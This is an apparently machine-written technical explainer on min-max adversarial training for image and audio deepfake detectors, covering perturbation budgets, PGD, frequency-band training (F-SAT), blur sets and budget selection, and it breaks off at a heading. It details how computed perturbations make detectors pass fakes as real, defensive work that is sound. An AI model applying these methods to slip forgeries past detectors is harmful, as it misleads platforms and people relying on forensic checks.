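# Min-max adversarial training of deepfake detectors

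## What the min-max objective asks of a detector

A deepfake detector is a classifier that labels an image, video or sound recording as real or fake, where "fake" means generated or manipulated by AI. Most detectors are neural networks, and like other neural networks they are vulnerable to small changes computed to mislead them. Such a change can often make a detector label a fake as real, even though a person comparing the two versions sees no difference. The altered input is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called a perturbation, written δ. Min-max adversarial training prepares a detector for such inputs. Each training step searches a limited set of perturbations for the one that raises the detector's error most, then adjusts the detector to lower its error on the perturbed input.

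### What a detector computes and how it learns

A detector receives an image as a grid of numbers. *Evading Deepfake-Image Detectors with White- and Black-Box Attacks* (Carlini and Farid, 2020) uses colour images 224 pixels on a side. Each image holds 150,528 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel, usually rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Many video detectors classify each frame separately. *Adversarial Deepfakes* (Hussain, Neekhara and colleagues, 2020) describes a typical pipeline in which a tracker finds the face, the software crops and resizes it, and a convolutional neural network (a network that looks for local patterns across the image) classifies the crop. Other detectors process a short run of frames together to use the way a face changes over time. Each detector outputs a score, taken here to be the probability *p* that the input is fake, and whoever runs the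 detector picks a threshold above which the label is "fake".

Training needs a number for how wrong a score is, and that number is the loss. With the label *y* equal to 1 for a fake and 0 for a real input, the usual choice is cross-entropy:

$$L(p, y) = -\,y \ln p \;-\; (1-y)\ln(1-p)$$

For a fake this is −ln *p*, which is close to zero when the detector is confident and correct and grows without limit as *p* falls towards zero. In one of Carlini and Farid's examples, a detector scored the synthetic profile photograph of an invented congressional candidate as 87% fake, a loss of about 0.14. After they added an imperceptible perturbation, the same detector scored the photograph as 99% real, a loss of about 4.6.

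Ordinary training looks for the weights θ (the network's adjustable numbers) that make the average loss over the *N* training examples as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

where $f_\theta(x_i)$ is the score that the detector with weights θ gives to input $x_i$. This average covers the inputs in the training set and puts no condition on the inputs right next to them. In their lecture notes *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) conclude that adversarial examples should not surprise anyone: a training procedure that minimises expected loss on natural data takes no account of an adversary, so there was never a reason to expect the result to withstand one.

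### How large a perturbation may be

No detector could cope with an attacker who could replace the whole picture, so the search is limited to a set of allowed perturbations, *S*. Researchers usually define *S* with a norm, which measures a perturbation's size, and a budget ε, the largest size allowed.

The l-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_j |\delta_j|$. According to *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026), the common budgets for deepfake detectors under this norm are 2/255 and 8/255. The denominator is 255 because an 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. Dividing by 255 puts these values on a scale from 0 to 1, so one level is 1/255. A budget of 8/255, about 0.031, therefore lets every colour value move by up to 8 levels in either direction.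 A red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, but a value of 3 can only end up between 0 and 11, because the result must still be a valid colour. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) includes this condition explicitly in its attack. All 150,528 values may change at once, each in its own direction.

The l2 norm is the Euclidean length, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_j \delta_j^2}$. It limits the total change, which an attacker can concentrate or spread out. Under an l2 budget of 0.1, one colour value could move by about 25 levels if no others changed, or all of them could move by about a fifteenth of a level. An image in which every value moved by the full 8/255 would have an l2 norm of roughly 12. A value of ε therefore means very little without the norm and the pixel scale.

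### The objective

With these pieces in place, the min-max objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\, \max_{\delta \in S}\; L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big) \Big]$$

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave the objective this form for neural networks in general, and Wang, Guo and Zuo (2021), in *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game*, wrote it out for a deepfake detector. For an input *x* with true label *y*, the detector scores *x* + δ, where δ is a perturbation from the set *S*, and *L* is the loss of that score. The inner maximisation, max over δ, finds the highest loss that any δ in *S* can produce for this input while the weights θ stay fixed. The expected value 𝔼 averages this highest loss over pairs (*x*, *y*) drawn from 𝒟, the distribution of real and fake media with their labels.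 In practice, the training set stands in for 𝒟. The outer minimisation, min over θ, chooses the weights that make this average as low as possible.

The label *y* does not change when δ does, because a fake with a little computed noise added is still a fake, and the detector should still flag it. The max is inside the average, so every input gets its own perturbation. If the max were outside, a single perturbation would have to work on all inputs at once, which is harder for the attacker. Replacing the max with an average over random changes gives ordinary data augmentation, according to the 2018 lecture notes.

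With cross-entropy loss and a threshold of 0.5, if the inner maximum for an image is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the detector correctly labels every version of that image within *S*, whichever attack produced it. This guarantee does not cover changes outside *S*. The average worst-case loss over many images can also be low even if a few of them have a high worst-case loss.

Some training objectives also include the loss on unperturbed inputs. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) weighted the clean and perturbed losses equally, and Wang and colleagues list a version that adds the worst-case loss, scaled by an adjustable multiplier, to the clean loss. Including the clean loss doesn't change the inner maximization problem.

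### The inner problem and the methods that solve it

The maximum is the highest loss attainable within *S*, which is a single number. The argmax, usually written δ*, is the perturbation that attains this loss, and it has as many entries as the image. Training requires the argmax because the weight update uses the gradient of the loss at the input *x* + δ*. The two are easy to mix up, and notation in the field is loose on this point (the 2018 lecture notes define δ* with "max" in one place).

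A linear detector shows both in closed form. Suppose the detector multiplies each input value by a weight $w_j$, adds everything up with a constant to get a total *z*, and converts *z* to the probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. To raise the loss on a fake under an l-infinity budget, one lowers *z* as far as the budget permits, by subtracting ε from each value with a positive weight and adding ε to each value with a negative one. That gives

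$$\delta^* = -\,\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w), \qquad \max_{\delta\in S} L = \ln\!\big(1 + e^{\,\varepsilon\|w\|_1 - z}\big)$$

where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Say each of the 150,528 weights has size 0.001 and the detector scores a fake at 87%, so that *z* is about 1.90. Ignoring the limits of the valid colour range, a budget of 8/255 lowers *z* by 4.72. The score drops to about 6% and the loss rises from 0.14 to 2.88. Random noise of the same size, plus or minus 8/255 on each value, would typically shift *z* by about 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument in general terms: many tiny changes that all push the same way add up in proportion to the number of inputs, while random ones mostly cancel. It is also the reason why training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on the maximum.

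Deep networks have no such formula. Their loss has many separate peaks as δ varies, and finding the highest one exactly is generally infeasible, so practitioners approximate it. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly takes a small step that raises the loss, then moves back into *S* if the step left it.

PGD is one method of approximately solving the inner maximisation in min-max training, so it is not an alternative to min-max training. Mądry and colleagues likewise treat earlier attacks as different attempts to solve the inner problem. Other solvers include the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of full size ε along the sign of the gradient. Wang and colleagues also train a second neural network, a generator, to produce the changes. Any solver that stays within *S* returns a loss no higher than the true maximum, so for a given detector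 and input, the solver that reaches the higher loss is better. A solver that falls well short of the maximum makes the detector look safer than it is.

Training methods also differ in whether they compute fresh perturbations or reuse stored ones. The weights θ appear inside the max, so each time the outer step changes them, the worst perturbation may change too. Online adversarial training therefore computes new perturbations against the current detector at every update, as Goodfellow and colleagues did in 2014. The alternative is to make perturbed inputs once, against an earlier or different detector, and add them to the training data. These examples may be within the budget but far from the worst case for the current detector, which can learn those particular images and remain weak against other perturbations in *S*.

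Descriptions of the method often don't make this distinction clear. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) defines adversarial training as augmenting the training data with adversarial examples, which covers both practices. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), specifies that the examples are generated iteratively during training. Since PGD can produce either kind of example, we can't tell from the phrase "trained on PGD examples" whether someone solved the min-max problem even approximately.

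### Attackers and scores

A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the detector, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. The inner maximisation is a white-box attack that the trainer runs on their own model. A transfer attacker lacks that access, so they train or download a substitute detector, compute perturbations on it, and submit the results to the target, hoping that both detectors make the same mistakes. NIST classes this as a black-box attack, along with attacks that query the target and use its answers.

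Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed inputs that a detector classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under attack, and is meaningful only when the attack and its budget are stated. In *Robust and Calibrated Detection of Authentic Multimedia Content*, Hashmi, Elsayed and colleagues (2025) tested the detector D3 on 1,000 real and 1,000 fake images and measured a clean accuracy of 83.9%. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, its robust accuracy was 1.75%.

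The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs that the detector misclassifies. Mamede and colleagues count only fakes that the detector caught before the attack, so that its ordinary mistakes do not inflate the rate. D3 caught 736 fakes before the attack and 24 after it, so its ASR on fakes is 712 out of 736, or 96.7%. The rate can mislead when clean accuracy is poor. Another detector in the same test caught only one of the 1,000 fakes before the attack, so its ASR of 100% on fakes is based on a single image.

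### From image classifiers to deepfake detectors

In 2013 two research groups independently showed that a gradient-based search could find adversarial examples for neural networks, but their searches were too slow to repeat throughout training. The following year, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced FGSM, which needs only one gradient per input and made adversarial training practical. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, adversarial training cut their network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. They already described the procedure as minimising the worst-case error.

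Mądry and colleagues turned that description into the formula above in 2017, drawing on a tradition in robust optimisation that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. They used PGD for the inner step. Against the strongest attacks they tried, their networks were more than 89% accurate on MNIST and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The CIFAR-10 result was a real advance at the time, but the network still got more than half of the attacked photographs wrong.

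In 2020, Carlini and Farid attacked a deepfake detector that had been trained on blurred and compressed images. It handled both well, but it was vulnerable to changes computed to fool it. Flipping the lowest-order bit of 1% of the pixels, which changes each by one level, was enough to make it label half of the fakes real. The same type of network trained to recognise everyday objects needed a distortion more than 16 times larger before its performance fell to chance. Detectors rely on faint traces left by the generating software, which are probably easy to cover up. Carlini and Farid turned to whole-level changes because saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit file rounded away their smallest perturbations.

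Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, tested two standard networks that caught over 95% of unperturbed fakes. Perturbations transferred from one network to the other cut the detection rate to under 27%, and white-box attacks cut it to zero or nearly zero. Hussain and colleagues extended the attack to video by perturbing the face in every frame, with an average success rate of 99% on uncompressed video. Compression undid much of the effect, but they recovered it by computing perturbations that kept working under blur, noise, shifts and resizing.

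The detectors in these older results had no adversarial training. A year later, Wang and colleagues brought the min-max objective to deepfake detection, mainly in the hope that a detector trained on harder examples would also recognise forgeries from methods absent from its training data. White-box attacks at 8/255 still succeed almost every time against the standard detectors tested in 2025 and 2026.

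## Choosing which input changes to train against

The developer has to choose the perturbation set *S* before the inner step can search it. A set that is too small leaves out attacks people will actually use, while one that is too large can make the task unlearnable. For deepfake detectors, even a relatively small set may be too large. All the sets below contain changes to the image or recording itself; perturbing the detector's hidden features is a separate technique.

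### Pixel bounds

The usual choice for images is the l-infinity budget combined with the valid colour range, which together form a box around each input:

$$S(x) = \{\delta :\; |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon \;\text{ and }\; 0 \le x_j + \delta_j \le 1 \;\text{ for every } j\}$$

The range of allowed changes depends on the image, because every colour value must stay between 0 and 1 after the change. A face against an overexposed background can be changed in fewer ways than the same face in front of a hedge, since overexposed values are already near 1 and can hardly increase. The colour range and the limit ε on the size of each change both apply to each value separately, so enforcing them takes little computation. The software clips the change $\delta_j$ to the interval from max(−ε, −$x_j$) to min(ε, 1 − $x_j$), where $x_j$ is the original value.

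The units of ε are easier to get wrong than the formula. Many networks expect normalised inputs, so the software first subtracts a mean from each colour value and divides by a standard deviation, typically about 0.225. If a trainer applies ε = 8/255 after this step instead of before it, the real budget in the original pixel units is only about 1.8/255. A small budget also allows few distinct changes in a saved 8-bit image. At 1/255, each colour value has three options (down one, unchanged, up one), compared with 17 at 8/255.

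For audio, ε limits how much each sample of the waveform can change, usually on a scale from −1 to 1. Some researchers instead limit the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares the strength of the speech with that of the perturbation. Unlike a fixed ε, an SNR limit allows larger perturbations in louder speech. *TransferBreaker* (2026), a defence for speech recognition, uses a limit of 27 decibels in its tests, at which the perturbation has about 4.5% of the speech's average amplitude.

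### What a larger budget costs

For a fixed detector, raising ε cannot lower the inner maximum, since the larger set contains everything in the smaller one. Training then has to cope with harder examples, and clean accuracy usually suffers. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a fast form of adversarial training, tests four training budgets on CIFAR-10 photographs. The network classified 87.9% of clean images correctly at 4/255 but only 67.7% at 16/255, and this 20-point loss is the real drawback of the larger budget. Accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack also fell, from 66.9% to 27.1%, but the attack seems to have grown along with the training budget, so this drop doesn't show that the larger budget was a mistake.

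Attackers do gain from a larger perturbation budget, though. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, measures transfer attacks computed on a group of detectors and used against a detector outside it. With ten iterations and the best step size for each budget, the attack success rate was 64.8% at 8/255 and 78.7% at 16/255. Random noise within the same budgets had a success rate of at most 15.9%.

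With photographs of animals, the harm from a large ε is mostly a matter of degree, because changing every colour value by eight levels doesn't turn a cat into a dog. The evidence that an image is fake may be much smaller than eight levels. Suppose a fake consists of a plausible picture *c* plus a faint trace *t* left by the generating software, and no entry of *t* is larger than τ in magnitude. If ε is at least τ, then δ = −*t* is in the set, and the inner step can give the detector *c* itself, labelled "fake".

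If real images are perturbed too, half as much is enough. The search can add *t*/2 to the real image *c* and subtract *t*/2 from the fake, so that both become *c* + *t*/2. The detector then receives identical inputs with opposite labels, so its best output is 0.5, with a loss of ln 2 each time. A trace of four levels could vanish this way at ε = 2/255, the smaller of the two common budgets. This is only a sketch, because actual training sets don't consist of such matched pairs and nobody can measure τ directly. But it explains why a budget that looks tiny to a person may be large enough to hide the trace.

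Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give evidence in *Frequency Bias Matters* that the traces are fragile. An image can be split into slow variations across the picture (low frequencies) and fine detail (high frequencies). The fakes they examined came from generative adversarial networks, an older family of image generators, and differed from real photographs mostly in the high frequencies. The team trained four standard networks on these images, both whole and with the high frequencies removed. Removing the high frequencies lowered accuracy on the familiar kind of fake, but for two of the four networks it markedly raised accuracy on fakes from another generator and on compressed, noisy or FGSM-attacked fakes. In another test, a small detector improved on unfamiliar and perturbed fakes for about six passes through the training data, then got worse. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to the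 detector fitting finer and finer detail.

High frequencies contain much of the evidence that an input is fake, but they are also where small perturbations do the most damage. Discarding them lowers accuracy, and letting the inner maximization step change the whole input at once may leave the detector nothing to learn from.

### One budget for both classes, or a different one for fakes

The standard objective uses the same ε for real and fake inputs, but most attackers only care about getting fakes classified as real. Mamede and colleagues' attacker alters fake images until their scores drop below the detector's threshold, and leaves real images unchanged. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) assumes the same for audio, with the attacker adding a small perturbation to a fake recording so that it passes as genuine. *Asymmetric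 Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) makes the general argument using spam. Spammers want junk to look like ordinary mail and never the reverse, so only the spam class is sensitive.

A trainer can act on this by using two budgets, ε_fake and ε_real, and setting ε_real lower than ε_fake or to zero. In the sketch above, the two classes can become identical once ε_fake + ε_real reaches τ, so lowering ε_real lets ε_fake rise by the same amount before that happens. *GAT* (2019), a method for detecting adversarial examples, offers a precedent. It trains each detector on unaltered samples of its own class and perturbed samples from the other classes.

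If ε_real is zero, computed noise appears only on fakes during training, so the detector may learn to look for the noise instead of forgery. Wang and colleagues alter both real and fake training images partly to keep the two classes balanced. Some attackers may also want the detector to label real inputs as fake, for instance to get a genuine recording dismissed. A small but nonzero ε_real, say 2/255 against 8/255 for fakes, looks like a reasonable compromise, though how well it works for deepfake detectors still seems to be an open question.

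### F-SAT: restricting the search to a frequency band

Another way to protect the evidence is to limit where the perturbation can go. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *I Can Hear You*, did this for voice recordings with a method they call frequency-selective adversarial training, or F-SAT. Their detector, RawNet3, takes in the raw waveform. When they filtered out low frequencies, its accuracy on real speech began to fall sharply once the filter reached about 4 kHz, and its accuracy on fakes at about 6 kHz. The detector was evidently relying on the upper part of the range. (They describe these frequencies as imperceptible, which goes too far. People hear sounds between 4 and 8 kHz perfectly well, although small changes there are easy to miss.)

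For each training recording, the inner step of F-SAT works as follows.

1. A short-time Fourier transform cuts the waveform into short overlapping windows and breaks each one down into frequencies. Each entry of the result has a magnitude $X_\rho$, which is the strength of that frequency, and a phase $X_\varphi$, which is the position of the wave in its cycle.
2. A mask *D* selects a band. The band edges become row numbers through the formula frequency × transform length ÷ sampling rate. With 16,000 samples a second and a 512-point transform, 4 kHz is row 128 and 8 kHz is row 256, the top of the range.
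3. The perturbation changes the magnitudes inside the band and leaves every phase alone, giving $X' = (X_\rho + D\delta)\,e^{jX_\varphi}$.
4. The inverse transform turns *X′* back into a waveform. RawNet3 scores it, and the software computes how the loss changes with each perturbed magnitude.
5. Every entry inside the band moves by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection then returns any entry that has gone beyond ε to the limit.
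6. After a fixed number of rounds, RawNet3 trains on the last waveform together with the original one.

The published update formula applies the limit to the waveform, but the stated test budgets apply to the magnitudes, and the steps above also limit the magnitudes. The inverse transform in step 4 ensures that the detector always trains on a recording that could exist. Magnitudes, like pixels, have a valid range because they cannot be negative. If the perturbation pushes a very small magnitude below zero, it reverses the phase at that point, so the phase is preserved exactly only where the sound is stronger than the perturbation.

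Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of training RawNet3 using F1, a score that combines precision and recall and is at best 1. The waveform attack perturbs the samples directly, and the frequency attack perturbs magnitudes. All rows after the first include random augmentation with noise, filters and similar distortions.

| Training of RawNet3 | Clean | Waveform attack | Frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
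| No augmentation | 0.861 | 0.134 | 0.202 |
| Augmentation alone | 0.968 | 0.693 | 0.613 |
| Waveform adversarial training | 0.891 | 0.211 | 0.207 |
| F-SAT, 0–8 kHz | 0.898 | 0.877 | 0.862 |
| F-SAT, 2–8 kHz | 0.940 | 0.831 | 0.836 |
| F-SAT, 4–8 kHz | 0.974 | 0.910 | 0.924 |
| F-SAT, 6–8 kHz | 0.952 | 0.879 | 0.907 |

Ordinary adversarial training on the waveform made the detector worse at everything, including the attack it had trained against. Under that attack it recognised 87.1% of real recordings but only 12.4% of fakes, so it called nearly everything real. Zhang and colleagues suspect that freely changing the waveform disrupts most of the features that separate real from fake. That fits the sketch of the vanishing trace, but a badly chosen ε could also have caused the failure, and the comparison includes only one waveform-trained detector.

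In the F-SAT rows, perturbing magnitudes over the whole frequency range raised the scores under attack from about 0.21 to above 0.86, so most of the robustness seems to come from perturbing magnitudes instead of samples. Restricting the perturbation to a band mainly raised the clean score, from 0.898 to 0.974, and added a few points under attack. When Zhang and colleagues trained against phase changes in the high band, accuracy on unattacked recordings dropped substantially.

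The 4–8 kHz band scored best in all three columns of the table, but its lead over 6–8 kHz on unattacked audio is doubtful. With the 6–8 kHz band, the detector correctly classified 97.1% of real recordings and 97.4% of fakes, which on a balanced test set would give an F1 of about 0.97 rather than the 0.952 in the table. Under attack, 4–8 kHz still has a modest advantage.

A bigger reservation is that the attacks behind these scores used only two PGD iterations, with short steps. For the frequency attack, ε was 0.001 and each step was 0.0004, so two steps from the original recording cover at most 0.0008. The waveform attack had the same ratio of step size to ε. Unless the attacks started from a random point, they couldn't reach the edge of the allowed range.

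Results with five iterations are less flattering. Accuracy under the waveform attack fell from 90.2% to 66.7% on real recordings and from 88.0% to 80.9% on fakes. For the frequency attack, the outcome depended on the band under attack:

| Band attacked | Real, 2 iterations | Real, 5 iterations | Fake, 2 iterations | Fake, 5 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–8 kHz | 87.0% | 63.8% | 86.3% | 69.4% |
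| 2–8 kHz | 93.1% | 83.5% | 89.5% | 82.6% |
| 4–8 kHz | 96.7% | 96.2% | 94.6% | 93.4% |
| 6–8 kHz | 96.5% | 95.7% | 95.6% | 95.3% |

The stronger attack had little effect on the detector when confined to the frequency band used in training. When the attack could also change the low frequencies, which training had left out, the detector mislabeled roughly a third of all recordings. The frequency score of 0.924 is an average over these four bands, two of which lie entirely inside the trained band. Even so, F-SAT was far better than augmentation alone, with which the detector correctly classified 7.5% of real recordings and 14.9% of fakes under the five-iteration attack on the whole frequency range.

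The test perturbations were also very quiet, with an SNR of 58.4 decibels for the waveform attack and 68.7 for the frequency attack. The 27-decibel limit in *TransferBreaker* allows a perturbation about 37 times the amplitude of the F-SAT waveform attack. *Adversarial Attacks on Audio Deepfake Detection* (2025), a comparison of attacks, uses PGD budgets from 0.003 to 0.06, while the F-SAT waveform attack uses 0.0001. If both use the usual waveform scale, the smallest of those budgets is 30 times larger than F-SAT's. The F-SAT results are therefore only weak evidence of how the detector would perform against a determined attacker, though they are good evidence that the shape of the perturbation set matters.

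Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) have since tried the same band with a different network in *Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation*. They perturb the mel-spectrogram, a table of sound energy whose frequency steps follow human hearing and widen at higher frequencies. The range from 4 to 8 kHz takes up about 20 of its 80 rows. Perturbing this table directly avoids converting back to a waveform at every step, but because neighbouring windows overlap, some perturbed tables may not correspond to any possible recording.

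The measure is the equal error rate, the error at the threshold where the detector misses fakes as often as it flags real recordings. On unattacked recordings, with fakes from tools absent from training, the rate was 1.19% without adversarial training. Training against perturbations in the high band lowered it to 0.91%, using the full range lowered it to 1.15%, and using the low band alone raised it to 1.28%. This order agrees with F-SAT, although the differences are small and have no error bars.

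Cui and colleagues also tested an attack that put all of the perturbation into the unprotected range below 4 kHz. The error rate of their full system rose from 0.53% to 7.93%, compared with 22.10% for the baseline. The protection therefore carried over to the lower band to some extent, although a second new component in the full system may explain part of the improvement. An attacker who could use both bands at the same ε would do at least as well as one confined to the lower band.

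### Blur instead of added noise

The set can consist of changes other than added noise, such as blurring. Wang and colleagues (2021) let the inner step choose how much to blur each pixel. Their main aim was to catch unfamiliar forgeries, so they targeted high-frequency artefacts, which they considered easy for a network to spot but too specific to one forgery method. Blurring these artefacts away should force the detector to look for more general signs of forgery.

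Each pixel gets its own width σ. The software replaces the pixel with a weighted average of the 9-by-9 block around it, where the weights follow a Gaussian bell curve of width σ. A large σ smooths away the detail at that spot, and a σ near zero leaves it intact. All widths start at 1, so the image is slightly blurred before the search begins, and a single gradient step then adjusts them:

$$\sigma^{adv} = \sigma + \varepsilon\,\nabla_{\sigma} L$$

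Unlike FGSM, this step uses the gradient's size as well as its sign, so the blur changes most where the loss is most sensitive to it. Because there is no projection, ε sets the step length but does not cap the total change. In a second version, two neural networks produce the map of blur widths, one for real images and the other for fakes.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a detector on NeuralTextures, one of the four forgery methods in the FaceForensics++ video collection, and tested it on the other three and on two further collections. They measured AUC, the chance that the detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random real image, so guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training gave an average AUC of 64.1% over the five unfamiliar test sets. Adversarial training gave 67.9% with FGSM noise and 66.5% with small shifts of pixel positions. Blur chosen by gradient gave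 69.3%, blur from the two networks 70.9%, and the networks' blur combined with FGSM noise 72.3%. On NeuralTextures itself, the combination lowered AUC only slightly, from 98.8% to 98.4%.

Ordinary random blurring gave only 64.3%, which suggests that searching for damaging blur matters more than the blur itself. For changes in video quality, the two-network version did only slightly better than plain augmentation. It raised the score of a detector trained on uncompressed video and tested on lightly compressed video from 66.4% to 95.9%, while augmentation with JPEG compression reached 95.1%. On FaceSwap forgeries, even the best version reached only 50.1%, no better than chance.

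These results all come from tests on unaltered forgeries. Wang and colleagues tested their blur as an attack only on classifiers of everyday objects, so the deepfake results provide little evidence about white-box robustness. A set of input changes that helps a detector generalise to new forgeries may not help it resist computed perturbations, and vice versa.

### Frequency and semantic sets for image detectors

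In principle, the F-SAT construction carries over to images. One would apply a two-dimensional Fourier transform, perturb the amplitudes (strengths) in a chosen frequency band, keep the phases, transform back and clip to valid colours. *FreqDebias* (2025) supports this split between amplitude and phase, since it attributes forgery artefacts, colour and style to the amplitudes and the picture's meaning to the phases. Its training method mixes up the dominant amplitudes so that the detector uses a wider range of frequencies. *Towards Sustainable Universal Deepfake Detection with Frequency-Domain Masking* (2025) blanks out whole bands. Neither method searches for the change that most degrades the current detector's performance, so both are augmentation rather than min-max training. *FrePGAN* (2022) came closer to min-max training by adversarially training a network to produce perturbations in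 the frequency domain.

Liu and colleagues' frequency alignment adjusts the spectrum of a fake to match that of real images. The aligned fakes can evade detectors that the attacker has no access to, and they can also serve as training data. The method puts the vanishing trace into practice, except that the change depends on the images rather than on the detector being trained.

A band mask for images would need its own tests. JPEG compression discards fine detail first, so an attacker who expects compression has a reason to put the perturbation into lower frequencies. Training only against high-frequency perturbations would miss those attacks.

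*Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) searches over the random noise from which a diffusion model (the kind of generator behind most current image tools) builds a picture, rather than editing pixels directly. The search consistently turned detectable images into undetectable ones. Every result is an ordinary output of the generator, with no added noise pattern, and including a small number of these images in the training data improved detection of fakes from other sources. The set of allowed changes covers only generated images, since a photograph has no starting noise. A limit on pixel changes would not describe this set well, because a small change in the starting noise can greatly alter many pixels. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) goes further by training the generator itself to produce forgeries that are harder to detect.

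To defend against the many attackers who will never compute a gradient, it may be better to train on a list of everyday edits. In *Proteus*, Müller, Bukkapatnam and Ahmed (2026) search through chains of audio edits such as re-encoding, added noise, reverberation and simulated internet calls. Some chains reliably reversed the output of their company's own detector while keeping the speech intelligible and the speaker recognisable, and the researchers use these chains to retrain it. *Robust Workflow Generation via Adversarial Learning for Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) trains an agent to pick from such a list and rewards it more the worse the detection system performs.

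With a list of edits, one can try every short chain and find the true maximum. But the number of chains grows quickly with length. A list of 50 edits gives 2,500 chains of two and 125,000 chains of three. A detector trained on such a list is also not trained against computed noise.

### Choosing the set and ε from the expected attacker

The order of the decisions matters, because ε has no meaning until the kind of change is settled.

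1. Decide which error the attacker wants. A service that screens uploads for deepfakes mainly has to worry about fakes that pass as real, which argues for a larger budget on fakes. A court or newsroom also has to consider attempts to discredit genuine material and should protect both classes.
2. Follow the file from the attacker to the detector. If the service resizes and compresses every upload, put those steps inside the training loop, so that the search favours perturbations that survive them. For files that arrive untouched, the full pixel box is realistic.
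3. Match the kind of change to the attacker's means. Someone with the detector's weights, or a good substitute for it, calls for gradient-based perturbations. Someone with ordinary editing software calls for a list of edits. For both, train on both sets and measure each separately.
4. Find the largest change the attacker can afford. A fake has to remain convincing, so listen to or look at perturbed examples at several budgets and note where the damage becomes obvious. This gives the ε for testing, and it should not shrink later because training turned out to be difficult.
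5. Try several training budgets on a fraction of the data, starting low, and watch clean accuracy for each class. Zhang and colleagues tuned F-SAT on a tenth of their recordings, where 0.01 worked best, and used 0.005 in the final run. If the detector starts giving nearly everything the same label, the set is probably destroying the evidence.
6. When that happens, change the shape of the set as well as its size. A smaller ε alone may not be enough: Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust AI-Generated Image Detection for Free*, a different group from the F-SAT one, lowered the PGD training budget for an image detector from 8/255 to 1/255, and clean accuracy stayed at about 51% throughout. A band mask, a lower ε for real inputs or a blur set are all worth trying.
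7. If clean accuracy allows, train with a somewhat larger ε than the one for testing. *TransferBreaker* trains at 22 decibels and tests at 27, which makes the training perturbations about 1.8 times as strong. Nobody has to listen to them, and the extra room makes up for a quick ten-step search that falls short of the true maximum.
8. Test on whatever the set leaves out. A detector trained on 4–8 kHz needs an attack on 0–4 kHz and another on the whole range, both at the ε from step 4.

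## Finding the worst perturbation: PGD and its alternatives

The next step after choosing the perturbation set *S* is to search it, usually with projected gradient descent (PGD). Here PGD performs gradient ascent on the loss, which is the same as gradient descent on the negative of the loss.

### PGD line by line

Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness in AI-Generated Detection*, apply PGD to detectors of AI-generated faces, and their version is the textbook one. With an l-infinity budget ε and a step size α, each round computes

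$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi_S\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(f_\theta(x+\delta_t),\,y)\big)\Big)$$

where $\Pi_S$ moves a point to the nearest point of *S*. Line by line:

1. Start at a random point. The software draws every entry of $\delta_0$ uniformly between −ε and ε and clips the result to valid colours.
2. Compute the gradient with respect to the input. The detector scores *x* + δ, the software compares the score with the true label, and backpropagation traces the loss back to the pixels. Ordinary training uses the same procedure to learn how each weight affects the loss. Here the weights stay fixed, and the output is an array the size of the image, with one slope for every colour value.
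3. Take a sign step. Values with a positive slope go up by α, and values with a negative slope go down by α.
4. Project back into *S*. For the pixel box this means clipping each value, and F-SAT does the same to the magnitudes in its frequency band.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 until *K* steps are done.
6. If time allows, restart from another random point and keep whichever perturbation gave the highest loss.

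The red value of 120 in the earlier example may range from 112 to 128 at ε = 8/255. If α is 2/255, the random start puts the value at 125, and the slope is negative every time, then six steps bring it down to 113. A seventh would take it to 111, so the projection returns it to 112, where it stays. A value that starts at one edge may need to reach the other, so *K*α should be at least 2ε. At this budget, eight steps of 2/255 are just enough.

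Line 3 uses the sign of the gradient so that steps don't shrink when the detector is confident. For a fake that the detector scores at *p*, cross-entropy multiplies the gradient by 1 − *p*. At 99.99% confidence that factor is 0.0001, so a step proportional to the gradient would hardly change the image. The sign step instead moves every value by α. It fails only if the computed gradient rounds to exactly zero, because its sign is then zero and PGD stays where it started. Under an l2 budget, the usual step is α times the gradient divided by its length, and the projection shrinks δ to length ε if it is longer.

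The gradient also has to pass through every step between the pixels and the loss. Sun and colleagues have a second detector that reconstructs the image with a diffusion model and classifies the difference between the original and the reconstruction. In their published algorithm, however, the attack takes its gradient from the classifier applied directly to the pixels. The inner step therefore attacks a different function from the one the outer step trains, and the perturbations may be far from the worst ones for the complete detector.

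### When one step is enough

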